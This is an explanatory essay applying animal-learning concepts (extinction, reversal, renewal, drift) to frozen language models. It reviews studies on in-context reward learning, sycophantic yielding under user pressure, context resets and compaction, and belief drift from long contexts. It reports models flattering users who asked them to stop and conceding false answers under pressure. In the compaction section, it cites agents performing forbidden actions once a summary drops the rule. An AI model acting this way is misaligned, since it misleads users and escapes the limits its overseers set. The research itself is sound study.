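In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can learn from feedback in the context window, using classification tasks. In one, the model assigned bank customers' questions to 77 categories. It was never given the correct answer, only told whether its own answer was right. With a record of its past attempts in the context window, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, went from 6.2 percent correct to 72.2 percent. The examples alone were not enough, since the models barely improved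 when the researchers removed the feedback or reversed it so that right answers counted as wrong.

The models learned far better from successes than from failures. The simplest version of the method did not learn effectively when the record contained every attempt, including wrong ones marked as wrong, but it worked once a program deleted the failures. A second version, which showed the model a random selection of past attempts each time, could still learn with failures included, but less well than without them.

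When rewards stop, every new attempt fails. In the version that deletes failures, the record would then stop growing. The model would keep reading a list of old successes and have no reason to change, however many times it failed. A developer could therefore accidentally prevent extinction through the choice of what to save.

Larger models can use scores more flexibly. In *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 played the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach 24. After each attempt, the same model scored each step from 0 to 3, using a different prompt. The next prompt contained all earlier attempts and their scores. Within 50 attempts, the model had found a correct solution to 90 percent of 100 problems. Taking the best of many independent attempts solved 49 percent, even though that method used the true answers to choose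 among them.

In another version, every score was zero from the start, and performance was lower. This shows that real scores helped, but not what a model does when scores it has relied on disappear.

Earlier models struggled with simpler tasks. In slot-machine experiments described by Song, Moeini and colleagues, including *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* by Krishnamurthy and others (2024), language models often needed artificial help and still did worse than standard algorithms. Newer models have improved a good deal at learning from reward, as Bugaud (2026) found in *CheeseBench*, a set of nine text versions of classic rodent experiments. The prompt did not explain any task, but told the model to maximize reward, repeat what brought positive reward and change its behavior after negative reward.

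Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 86.7 percent of trials on average, against 38 percent for random actions and a rough reference of 78.9 percent for rodents. Bugaud estimated the rodent figure from published learning curves and counted each model's best result from three ways of drawing the scene, so the claim that a model beats a mouse is only loosely supported. Even some small models easily learned to press the rewarded lever, and one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, succeeded every time. None of the nine tasks removes the reward after the model has learned to get it.

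### When the better option changes

The most detailed evidence on what models do when a choice stops being the best one comes from Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a game with two planets, E and V. Visiting a planet brought either a gain or a loss of 100 gold coins. The odds depended on a hidden state:

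- In one state, E won 80 percent of the time and V 20 percent.
- In another, the odds were the other way round.
- In the third, both planets won half of the time.

The state changed once at least 7 of the last 10 choices were on target, or after 16 trials otherwise. In the "fixed" schedule, the three states came in a set order. In the "random" schedule, the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials on each schedule. On every trial, the prompt contained every past choice and outcome, along with a warning that which planet was better "may change multiple times".

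| Player | Schedule | Switched planet after a loss | Trials spent on the old choice after a reversal | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
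| People | – | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

All three models stayed with a planet after more than 93 percent of wins, but they reacted much less to losses than people did. Psychologists use the term perseveration for continuing to choose an option after it has stopped being the better one. Some perseveration is reasonable, since even the better planet lost 20 percent of the time. But a loss is four times as likely on a planet that wins 20 percent of the time as on one that wins 80 percent, and two losses in a row are 16 times as likely. A player who knew the possible odds would suspect a change after two or three losses.

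Much of this is not visible in the total number of wins. Under the random schedule, Gemini won almost as often as people did, although it stayed with the old choice more than three times as long. But under the fixed schedule, DeepSeek won fewer times than the roughly 125 expected from tossing a coin. The design penalizes staying with the old choice, because a state ends early when the model chooses well but lasts up to 16 trials when it chooses badly.

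DeepSeek spent an average of 19.6 or 27.4 trials on the old choice, but these figures overstate how long it was wrong. No state lasted more than 16 trials, so the count must continue past later changes of state, when the old choice may have become the better one again. DeepSeek still clearly hardly reacted to losses. The human figures appear to come from an earlier experiment with a similar task, so differences in instructions or format could explain part of the gap between people and models.

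The researchers fitted the players' choices with a Rescorla-Wagner rule with separate learning rates for wins and losses. DeepSeek's rates under the fixed schedule were 0.42 for wins and 0.03 for losses. People's were 0.94 and 0.76. With the fitted rates, a planet that starts at the highest possible value would fall to neutral after one loss for people, 3 losses in a row for Gemini, 6 for GPT-5.2 and 27 for DeepSeek.

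Gemini learned from losses at about the same rate as from wins, so slow learning from losses does not explain its rigidity. The fit suggests that Gemini almost always chose whichever planet was ahead. If one planet leads by half a point on a scale from −1 to 1, the fitted rule gives Gemini a 98 percent chance of choosing it and people a 66 percent chance. People try the less promising planet more often, which helps them discover when it has improved.

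These explanations depend on the form of the rule. The researchers also fitted a version in which the player revises its estimate of the planet it did not choose, and in that version Gemini did learn more than twice as fast from wins as from losses. They warn against treating the learning rates as measurements of something inside the model.

Reversal also differs from extinction. When E stops being the better planet, V starts to give rewards, so the model has an alternative, and its wins there encourage it to keep switching. E still wins one time in five. The model also has to choose a planet on every trial, whereas a rat can stop pressing its lever and do something else. An animal also gets no warning that the reward may stop. The experiment shows that a frozen model can adjust a choice to new odds, often slowly, under conditions that make the adjustment easier than extinction would be.

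### Why losses may count for less

*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) found an even stronger bias toward good news in an earlier experiment, where Claude 1.2, an Anthropic model from 2023, chose between slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. The learning rate that best fit its choices was 0.86 for outcomes better than expected and 0.08 for worse ones.

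With those rates, the value the model assigns to a machine falls from the full 50 cents to about 22 cents after ten misses in a row. A single win would then raise it to 46 cents. One win could thus undo most of the effect of a long run of misses, which would make a behavior that is still occasionally rewarded very hard to eliminate.

Seven other models, including GPT-4, showed the same asymmetry. People show it too, though less strongly. Networks trained specifically to do well at such tasks also developed it, which suggests that it can be a good strategy there and may not be a defect. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt attributed the past choices to someone else, and it reversed for machines that the model had not chosen but whose results it could see.

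### When the prompt states a rule

Instructions can make a model less sensitive to what happens afterward. Psychologists have long known that the same is true of people. Someone who is told how a game works often keeps following the advice after the game changes, while someone who worked it out alone notices the change sooner.

In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (2026), Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt tested this with rock-paper-scissors. On each of 80 trials, a model chose to play against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 trials, one of them, for example Sam, was the easy opponent, and the model won 70 percent of its games against him, tied 15 percent and lost 15 percent. For the last 40, the researchers swapped the two opponents' odds. In half of the conditions, the prompt included a hint, such as "Sam is not very good at this game", which stayed in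 the prompt after the swap made it false.

All four models were less sensitive to the change when they had the hint. GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast barely adjusted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adjusted more. Letting a model reason at length before choosing made little difference overall, though the effect varied by model.

Giving some weight to a statement in the prompt is sensible because a few bad games against a weak opponent prove little, but forty trials provide more evidence. A model with a 70 percent chance of winning each game would win 3 or fewer of 20 games less than once in a million attempts. A model that won only 3 of 20 games against Sam and still chose Sam would be trusting the hint far more than the evidence justifies.

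GPT-5.2 was also tested in the planet experiment, where it left the old choice after about 7 to 11 trials. The prompt in that experiment warned of changes, while the rock-paper-scissors prompt described the opponent's skill as if it were permanent. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a frozen model's response to lost reward depends heavily on what the developer has written. A system prompt saying that users like encouragement might keep a model flattering people who have plainly asked it to stop, though Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt did not test anything like this.

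### Repeating whatever is frequent

A model may also repeat a choice because that choice appears often in its context window. Language models learn to predict text, and text that has repeated something 20 times is likely to repeat it again. If this tendency outweighed the effect of the outcomes, extinction would never begin, because every unrewarded attempt would add another example of the choice to the context window.

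A model that only copies would choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the record. If the record contains 18 choices of button A and 2 of button B, the next choice has a 90 percent chance of being A. Each new choice is added to the record, so A's share could drift within a single conversation, but its average over many conversations would stay at 90 percent however long they ran, whether A was rewarded every time or never.

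The failed learning in the experiments by Monea and colleagues is consistent with some copying of this kind, since leaving wrong answers in the record stopped the simple method from working even though each one had a label. Monea and colleagues interpret the failure as a sign that models learn poorly from mistakes without explicit reasoning. The experiments don't separate these explanations, which would require varying how often an option appears while keeping its rewards the same. The researchers also found that among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, larger ones learned better.

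Copying could also explain some of what models do when neither option is better. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), Wang, Ward and Zhang gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model two options that each paid 25 percent of the time. People split their choices about evenly. When set to nearly always pick its most probable answer, each model chose the same option at least 80 percent of the time in 90 percent or more of the runs. The models almost always chose the first-named option on the first trial, and early wins or repetition then seem to have made a preference persist. Any early wins came by chance, and the options paid equally often, so reward alone gave no lasting reason for the preference.

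### How many misses should it take?

A miss means more when reward was reliable. If a behavior paid with probability *p* and still does, the chance of *n* misses in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a lever rewards 90 percent of presses, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If it rewards 10 percent of presses, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Ten straight misses are therefore overwhelming evidence that the first lever has stopped working, but very weak evidence that the second has.

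To turn this into a belief, the learner also needs to know how likely it was beforehand that the reward had stopped. Call that probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the probability that the reward has stopped after *n* misses is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ)

The table uses a *q* of 1 percent. It assumes that the learner knows *p* and that, if the reward has stopped, it stopped just before the first miss.

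| Chance of reward while the lever works | Chance of ten misses in a row if it still works | Belief after ten misses that it has stopped | Misses needed to be 95 percent sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 billion | almost 100% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 91% | 11 |
| 25% | 5.6% | 15% | 27 |
| 10% | 35% | 3% | 72 |

An ideal learner should therefore keep responding much longer after rewards stop if they had been sparse. This suggests that the partial reinforcement extinction effect may occur because the animal needs more misses to tell that anything has changed. One common account is that the animal has learned to tolerate disappointment. Both explanations could be true, but the need for more evidence applies to any learner that weighs evidence sensibly, whether or not it has anything like frustration.

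Whether language models weigh misses this way is uncertain. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, looked at the question in small transformers, the type of network that most language models use. They trained the networks on slot-machine games and then checked them against two requirements that any ideal learner of this kind must meet:

- If the odds are constant, the order of past wins and losses carries no information, so shuffling the record should not change the next choice.
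- A learner's beliefs should not be expected to move in a known direction. If the network imagines many possible continuations of the game, its later choice probabilities should on average equal its present ones.

The networks failed both tests, even when they did about as well as Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues cite Falck and others (2024), who found that larger models, including GPT-4, also failed the requirement about imagined continuations. Good results therefore do not prove that a model weighs evidence as the table assumes.

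Failing the shuffling test isn't necessarily bad for extinction, because the test is designed for odds that never change. When the odds can change, the order of outcomes matters. Ten wins followed by ten misses suggest that the reward has stopped, while the same outcomes in a mixed order do not. A model that gives recent outcomes more weight would detect a stop sooner than the player described earlier, who needed 51 misses. The tests show that the networks depart from the ideal, but not whether this would make them quicker or slower to detect a stop.

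The experiment with the rigid slot-machine players offers a hint about whether real language models respond to how surprising a loss is. With the strictest settings, the DeepSeek model switched after 3 percent of losses when both options paid 25 percent of the time, and after 2 percent when it could choose one that paid 75 percent of the time. The figures were 3 and 1 percent for Gemini 2.5, and 9 and 10 percent for GPT-4.1. These similar rates are compatible with insensitivity to surprise, since models that were sensitive to it might switch more when rewards were frequent. They don't establish it, because the models also had a good reason to stay with the better option, and the odds never changed in either condition.

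### When nothing pays

The closest case to extinction in these experiments is in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), where a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, tried to use a command-line tool that returned an error message. The experiment had six versions with 50 episodes each, and the model gave up in 43 of the 300 episodes. Its last messages were always coherent, and in one it explained that it would "stop trying to use the bash tool since it's not responding". Whether it gave up depended on the wording of the messages it received during the failure.

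In most episodes the model kept using the failed tool, but in some it stopped, with no change to its weights. But the model received explicit error messages when the tool failed, whereas a rat pressing a lever that no longer delivers food gets no such message. The model could have stopped because of the messages, without learning anything from repeated failure.

A direct test of extinction would need a history of reward followed by no reward. A developer could give a model a record in which pressing a button earned a reward either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time, with the same number of presses in each record. Every press would then fail, and the model could stop pressing without penalty. The ideal learner in the table would be 95 percent sure that rewards had stopped after about 4 misses following the 90 percent record and about 72 following the 10 percent record. A model that followed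 the simple Rescorla-Wagner rule would instead stop sooner after the 10 percent record. A model that only copied its record would press about equally often in both cases and would not stop.

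## Does a behavior lost in the context window come back?

A user complains about praise several times in one conversation, and the flattering model goes from praising the user in 30 percent of its replies to 5 percent. The user then opens a new conversation with the original prompt. The complaints are no longer in the context window, and the weights have not changed. The input *x* in the fixed-function argument is back at its starting value, so the probabilities are too, and the model again praises the user in 30 percent of its replies, starting with the first.

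### How a new session differs from relapse

This looks like renewal, because the behavior returns when the learner leaves the place where it faded. If the user waits a few days before opening the new conversation, it also looks like spontaneous recovery. But relapse in animals and people is usually partial, and it depends on how much time has passed and how many times the behavior has been extinguished. The students who shot at enemy vehicles clicked far more slowly when they came back after 48 hours than they had while the shots worked. The model goes back to exactly 30 percent, whether the break lasts ten seconds or a year. Even after a user has talked it out of flattery in 50 conversations, the model starts the next one at 30 percent, and the user needs about as many complaints as before to change it.

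In Bouton's account, two memories compete inside the animal. The model's tendency to flatter is in its weights, but the complaints existed only in the text of the conversation. A new conversation doesn't contain that text, so nothing competes with the tendency. The decline in flattery never lasted beyond the session, so it was not extinction in the strict sense, and "reset" describes the return better than "relapse".

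Reopening the old conversation, by contrast, puts the same text back into the context window, and the rate of flattery is 5 percent again, even a month later. A rat returned to its extinction chamber after a month would probably show spontaneous recovery. Time alone cannot bring back the flattery in the old conversation, but software can if it changes the stored text. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour made this kind of change.

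### Asking the model to forget

Instead of starting a new conversation, a user can ask the model to disregard what came before. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested how well this works on seven small and medium-sized models with public weights. Each model answered 500 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 500 harder ones from many fields. Before each question, a simulated user argued for a particular wrong answer, mildly at first and then insistently. Shnaidman compared the probability the model gave to that answer with the probability it gave when nobody had argued for it. Answering correctly is the trained behavior here, and the user's pressure suppresses it.

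On the harder questions, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9 percent without pressure and 92 percent after it. When the user then asked the model to ignore the earlier claims, the probability fell only to 75 percent. The same request worked almost perfectly for Qwen2.5-7B on the misconceptions, where the probability rose from 10 to 93 percent after pressure and fell to 11 percent after the request.

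Shnaidman counted a model as recovered on a set of questions only if its accuracy, probabilities and certainty were all close to their levels without pressure. Seven models and two sets of questions made 14 cases. Models recovered in 2 cases when asked to ignore the pressure, 2 when the user admitted to being wrong, 3 when asked to check their own answers, 11 when a neutral summary replaced the conversation, and all 14 when the conversation was deleted.

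Deleting all the pressure is almost certain to restore the model's earlier behavior, because frozen weights compute a fixed function and the input is then nearly the same as before the pressure. Partial deletion is more informative. In the five cases with the strongest after-effects, the wrong answer's probability was 46 percentage points above its normal level with the whole conversation in place. Removing the most insistent message reduced this gap to 41 points, and removing the two most insistent reduced it to 28. The gap disappeared only when all the pressure was removed.

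New text can also outweigh old text. Adding a passage of trusted evidence raised average accuracy from 37 to 93 percent without removing the conversation, although Shnaidman wrote the evidence from the answer key, which a real system would not have. Because the conversations also contained the model's own wrong replies, the experiment cannot separate the user's influence from the model's tendency to stay consistent with those replies.

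### Summaries as partial resets

Programs that run a model for hours produce more text than fits in the context window. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes the usual remedy, context compaction. When the history reaches a set fraction of the limit, a program replaces it with a shorter version. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the shorter version omits no longer reaches the model in later steps, even if the system stores the full history.

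Whether a faded behavior returns then depends on what the summary keeps. If the summary of the conversation about praise reads "The user is revising a cover letter and wants a shorter second paragraph", the flattery should return to roughly its original rate. If the summary also includes the user's dislike of praise, the rate should stay low.

Such requests seem especially likely to disappear. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real sessions with AI agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Scores on standard tasks barely changed, so a developer looking only at scores could miss the loss. Losing instructions can also affect safety. According to *Governance Decay* (2026), agents that reliably refuse a forbidden action while the rule is in the context window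 may perform it after a summary omits the rule.

The return of a behavior after compaction is the closest match in deployed systems to spontaneous recovery. *ConFER* (2024), a computational model of fear relapse, explains recovery much as Paskewitz and colleagues do. Over 21 simulated days, the link between a setting and the extinction memory weakens, while the decay of the original fear memory makes little difference. A summary can likewise omit the text that held a behavior back, while the tendency behind it stays in the weights. But compaction is triggered by the length of the text, not by elapsed time, and a summarizer that kept every prohibition would prevent the return.

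### How often correct answers return

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, looked more closely at which parts of a conversation keep a trained behavior suppressed. Their procedure had four steps:

1. The model had to answer a factual question correctly in two different wordings, to show that it knew the fact.
2. A simulated user pushed a wrong answer in up to four messages, by contradicting the model, asserting the answer confidently, insisting and finally appealing to authority.
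3. As soon as the model explicitly accepted the wrong answer, the researchers saved the conversation.
4. They asked the question again from separate copies of the saved conversation, each with a different part of the history removed or replaced.

Five small models produced 126 such cases.

| What the model could still read | Correct answers out of 126 |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 68 (54%) |
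| The conversation with the last pushing message replaced by neutral text | 78 (62%) |
| Only the original question and correct answer | 95 (75%) |
| The conversation without its last exchange | 96 (76%) |
| Nothing from the conversation | 114 (90%) |

The totals again show partial recovery after partial resets, but the models differed greatly. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B accounted for 46 of the cases and went from 7 correct answers with the whole conversation to 42 with none of it. The other four models together went from 61 of 80 to 72 of 80. Only Llama's difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. When they reran its 46 cases with corrected request settings, it gave 16 correct answers with the whole conversation and 41 in a fresh one. The effect is therefore real for this model, but its size depends partly on the software.

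Larger models did not generally benefit from a reset. Six models accessed through commercial servers accepted a wrong answer in 87 cases. They later answered 79 of these questions correctly in the same conversation and 75 in a fresh one. In these models, the correct answer mostly returned as soon as the user asked again without pressure.

With the whole conversation in context, the models failed to give the suppressed answer 58 times. They repeated the false answer in 20 of those cases and hedged or declined to answer in 36.

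Resetting the conversation also removes useful learning. Dutta and colleagues tested a policy that asked the model again in two fresh conversations whenever it changed its answer. If the two new answers agreed, the policy used that answer, and otherwise it gave none. This reduced lasting false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But when users had corrected a real mistake, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to zero, because the fresh conversations didn't contain the correction.

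### When deleting the evidence does not help

Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues studied unrewarded cooperation in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In each round of this game, two players choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Four models played 20 rounds against a program that always defected, so they got 0 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

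The models that could see the history of the game cooperated in the first round, but after the program defected once, only 4 percent in the unmodified condition still did. At round 14, the researchers deleted the records of the program's defections in one condition, kept only the last three rounds in a second and the last seven in a third, and changed nothing in the fourth, the unmodified condition.

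Cooperation did not return after the deletion. It fell by 5.06 percentage points, compared with 5.36 points when the researchers changed nothing. Monoli and colleagues conclude that by round 14 the models had settled into a pattern that lasted without the evidence behind it.

The setup explains much of this without assuming a settled pattern. The program kept defecting, so the models saw new evidence against cooperation immediately after the deletion. In half of the runs, the models also wrote reflections on their strategy, which stayed in the prompt and typically gave reasons to defect. Cooperation fell by 9.33 points after the deletion in the runs with reflections, but by only 0.79 in the runs without them.

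The comparison is also noisy. In half of the runs the models saw no history, so there was nothing to delete and the two conditions were nearly identical. Yet in those runs cooperation fell by 5.95 points in the deletion condition and by 0.69 in the unmodified one, a difference about as large as the effects under study.

Cooperation barely changed at round 14 among models that saw the history. They cooperated in 16.8 percent of the earlier rounds, but that average includes the first round, when practically all of them cooperated. Without the first round, the rate was about 10 percent before round 14 and about 9 percent after it.

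The experiment shows that deleting one kind of evidence may not revive a behavior when other text still supports the same conclusion, but not that a full reset would fail. Models that saw neither the history nor their own reflections cooperated half the time, both before and after round 14.

### How attention can extinguish a response

A response might also fade and return within one conversation, even with no text deleted from the context window. Whether this can happen depends on how the network uses the earlier text.

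Language models use attention to retrieve information from earlier in the context window. For each word, the network computes a key, which is like the label on a folder, and a value, which is like the folder's contents. When the network processes a new word, it computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys and retrieves a blend of the values, weighted toward the best matches. Most language models use softmax attention, in which the weights always add up to 100 percent.

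Linear attention takes less computation than standard attention. The network combines all the keys and values into a single table of fixed size, called the state, instead of keeping each one. The state changes with every word, even if the weights that produce the keys and values are frozen.

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, shows that several rules for updating this state are the same as formal theories of animal learning. The simplest rule only adds:

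new state = old state + key × value

DeltaNet, a variant of linear attention, corrects errors instead:

new state = old state + rate × key × (value − value the key already retrieves)

The second formula is the Rescorla-Wagner rule if the key stands for a cue, the value for the outcome and the state for the table of strengths. The term in brackets is then the outcome received minus the outcome expected. The proof substitutes one set of symbols for the other. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto showed in 1981 that the Rescorla-Wagner rule matches an error-correcting rule from engineering, so Qiao's addition is the link to attention.

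A cue without reward is a key with a value of zero. Under the additive rule, the network adds the key times zero, so its state stays the same however many unrewarded trials follow, and a purely additive network can never extinguish a response. Under the error-correcting rule, the bracketed term is negative, so the strength falls, as in the example of the rat and the tone.

A third rule shrinks the whole state by a fixed percentage at every step. The response to the cue weakens, but this is forgetting rather than extinction, because the response would weaken just as much if the network received entirely different cues.

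Qiao first applied the rules directly to artificial cues, then trained small networks to recall which outcome went with which cue. The training included no extinction, but Qiao tested the networks on it afterward.

| Kind of attention | Response lost when Qiao applied the rule directly | Response lost in trained one-layer networks |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0% | 0% |
| Additive with decay | 18% | 1% |
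| Error-correcting (DeltaNet) | 97% | 96% |
| Softmax | 50% | 99% |

The first-column figures for decay and error correction come from applying the formulas to ten unrewarded trials. With Qiao's learning rate of 0.3, the same as in the rat example, error correction leaves about 3 percent of the response. With Qiao's decay of 2 percent per trial, about 82 percent remains (0.98¹⁰).

The 50 percent loss for softmax only reflects the ratio of rewarded to unrewarded trials. When the keys are identical, softmax attention averages their values, and equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded trials average to half. With three times as many unrewarded trials, the loss would be 75 percent. The trained softmax networks lost 99 percent, so they must have learned to do more than average the values, perhaps by giving recent trials more weight.

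### Why the response did not recover

Qiao also proves that, under certain conditions, a response that has faded in such a state cannot come back by itself. After extinction, the response to cue A is whatever A's key retrieves from the state. Under the error-correcting rule, each later item changes that response by

rate × (overlap between A's key and the new key) × (correction for the new item)

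If the new key has zero overlap with A's key, the response does not change. The same is true under the additive rule, and under the decay rule the response can only shrink. Unrelated items therefore cannot revive the response, however many are added.

Extinction erased the original learning, as it does in the simple Rescorla-Wagner rule. Qiao tested this by rewarding the cue again after extinction. One rewarded trial produced a response only 1.06 times as large as the same trial produced for a new cue, so there were practically no savings (faster relearning of something learned before).

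The proof does not cover overlapping keys or networks with several layers, so Qiao tested 60 trained networks in 20 settings. The networks learned a response, lost it and then read unrelated items before Qiao tested the cue again.

At first, two-layer DeltaNet networks seemed to regain 8.11 percent of the original response on average. But the networks' predictions for any cue, even one never presented, shifted toward whatever outcome appeared in the context window. Some tests also came later in the text than any position used in training. When Qiao added a never-presented cue for comparison and kept the tests within the trained range, the largest average rise in any setting was 0.29 percent. The largest rise in a single network was 1.62 percent, but that network's response to the never-presented cue also rose by 1.19 percent.

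This is good evidence against spontaneous recovery in these networks, but some of the 60 used the additive rule and never lost the response, so they had nothing to recover. The evidence is also narrow because all the networks had one or two layers and learned artificial tasks. Softmax attention, which most language models use, matches none of the learning theories exactly, so the proof does not apply to it. The small softmax networks did not show recovery either, but that is weak evidence about a model with billions of weights.

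Softmax attention also differs in a way that matters for relapse, because the network can still access every rewarded and unrewarded trial as long as the text fits in the context window. Both records remain available, as they do in Bouton's account, and the behavior depends on how much weight the network gives to each.

### What relapse inside one conversation would look like

To test for renewal, a developer could write a record in which pressing a button brings a reward ten times in a blue room and then nothing ten times in a green room, and whose next line puts the model back in the blue room. As a simple approximation, suppose the network averages the rewards from past trials and counts trials from the current room three times as much as trials from another room. In the green room, the rewarded trials have a total weight of 10 and the unrewarded ones 30, so the network retrieves an average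 of 25 percent of the full reward. In the blue room, the weights are reversed, and the average is 75 percent.

In a third room, all the trials count equally, and the result is 50 percent, a smaller rise. If both the rewarded and the unrewarded trials took place in the blue room, the result is 50 percent there and anywhere else, so moving makes no difference. These results fall in the same order that Khoo and colleagues found in rats. The factor of three is invented, and trained networks do more than take averages, so this only shows that attention could produce renewal without any special mechanism. Renewal in this test would also be a sensible inference, since the record includes rewards for pressing the button in the blue room.

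A test of reinstatement could follow the rat experiment that Song and colleagues modeled. A day after extinction, the rats received two shocks without the tone, and a day later they heard the tone four times. In a context window, the model could receive coins twice without pressing anything and then get the button back. Qiao's false recovery shows why the test needs a second button that never paid. If the model becomes more likely to press both buttons, the free coins have made it expect reward in general, and the old response has not returned.

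To test for resurgence, a developer could use the plane game that Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues gave to students, in which a second key replaces the first and then stops working too. The game should also include a third key that never worked, because a model may try any other key once the second stops working. Only a preference for the first key over the third would count as resurgence.

To test a model for spontaneous recovery, developers must choose what will stand for time. They can insert unrelated text, as Qiao did, or write "Thirty days later" into the record. No time passes for the network itself, so the second method would test what the model has learned about how the world changes in a month.

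Qiao's experiment tests spontaneous recovery directly. There appear to be no published tests of renewal or reinstatement in a language model's context window, and there may be none of resurgence either.

Dutta and colleagues found a result resembling spontaneous recovery in Llama 3.2 3B. In 47 cases, the model had accepted a wrong answer after ordinary disagreement. When the researchers immediately asked the original question again in the same conversation, it answered 24 correctly. When they asked after five neutral exchanges, it answered 33 correctly, compared with 39 in a fresh conversation. With the question worded differently, the number rose similarly, from 29 to 37.

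With so few cases, the rise could partly be chance, and the model had lost the correct answers through disagreement, not through missing reward. The neutral exchanges also moved the wrong answer further back in the text, which may have weakened its influence. If so, a behavior could return within a single conversation because the text that suppressed it has less influence, even though that text is still in the context window.

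## Do long histories and saved memory make a frozen model drift?

A frozen model can change its behavior over a long conversation even if nobody praises, corrects or contradicts it, because every message adds to the context window. Drift is any gradual, unintended change in behavior, whether or not reward is involved, while extinction is specifically a decline caused by lack of reinforcement.

Drift in a long conversation can look like extinction. Suppose the flattering model praises the user in 30 percent of its replies at the start of a conversation about tax forms, and in 10 percent after 200 messages. The model may have adjusted because the user never responded to the praise, or 200 messages of dry text may have made dry replies more probable. A developer could replay the conversation, adding a warm response to each compliment and changing nothing else. If the flattery still fell to 10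 percent, the missing responses did not cause the decline.

### How arguing and reading change a model's answers

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured drift by asking a model a question, having it complete a long task, and then asking the question again with the task still in its context window. They call the answers "beliefs", though they measured only the models' answers and actions.

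The models did four kinds of task. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or a safety question. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's answer, for instance by presenting facts. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, and in the research task it searched for material itself. After reading or researching, the model answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

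| Model | Answers changed after debate | After persuasion with facts | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Debate and persuasion are poor examples of drift, because another model was trying to change the answer. The researchers also picked safety questions that one model answered and another refused, so the answers had plenty of room to change. The reading and research columns are better evidence, because nobody argued with those models. After reading, Grok 4 changed about 14 of every 51 answers.

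Some of these changes could be chance, since a model that picks words at random may answer the same question differently twice. The more convincing evidence is that every model's stated answers moved toward the politics of the text it had read. They moved further after conservative texts, probably because the models initially leaned progressive and had more room to move that way.

The models' actions shifted too. The researchers gave the models tools and had another model judge which position each choice of tool implied. In the persuasion task, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated answers mostly in the early rounds, but their actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. A developer who only asked a model for its opinions could miss part of the drift.

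It is less clear what in the text causes the change. When Geng and colleagues hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question, Grok 4's answers shifted about as much as before. They conclude that the general framing of the text matters more than specific information. But when Grok 4 read only the related sentences from conservative texts, it still changed 77 to 90 percent of its answers, compared with 90 percent after the full text. For Grok 4, either part of the text seems to have been enough to cause the change.

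AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary of this work by Geng, opens by describing Grok 4 as "trained on" the conservative texts. In the experiment, Grok 4 read them in its context window, and its weights did not change. Training would have carried the shift into every later conversation. Geng and colleagues measured the answers immediately after each task and did not determine how long the changes last as a conversation continues.

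### Cooperation over 500 rounds

Reward and drift are harder to separate when a model plays a game for points. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. The models could read every player's decisions from the most recent rounds, and the researchers varied the number of visible rounds from none to 80.

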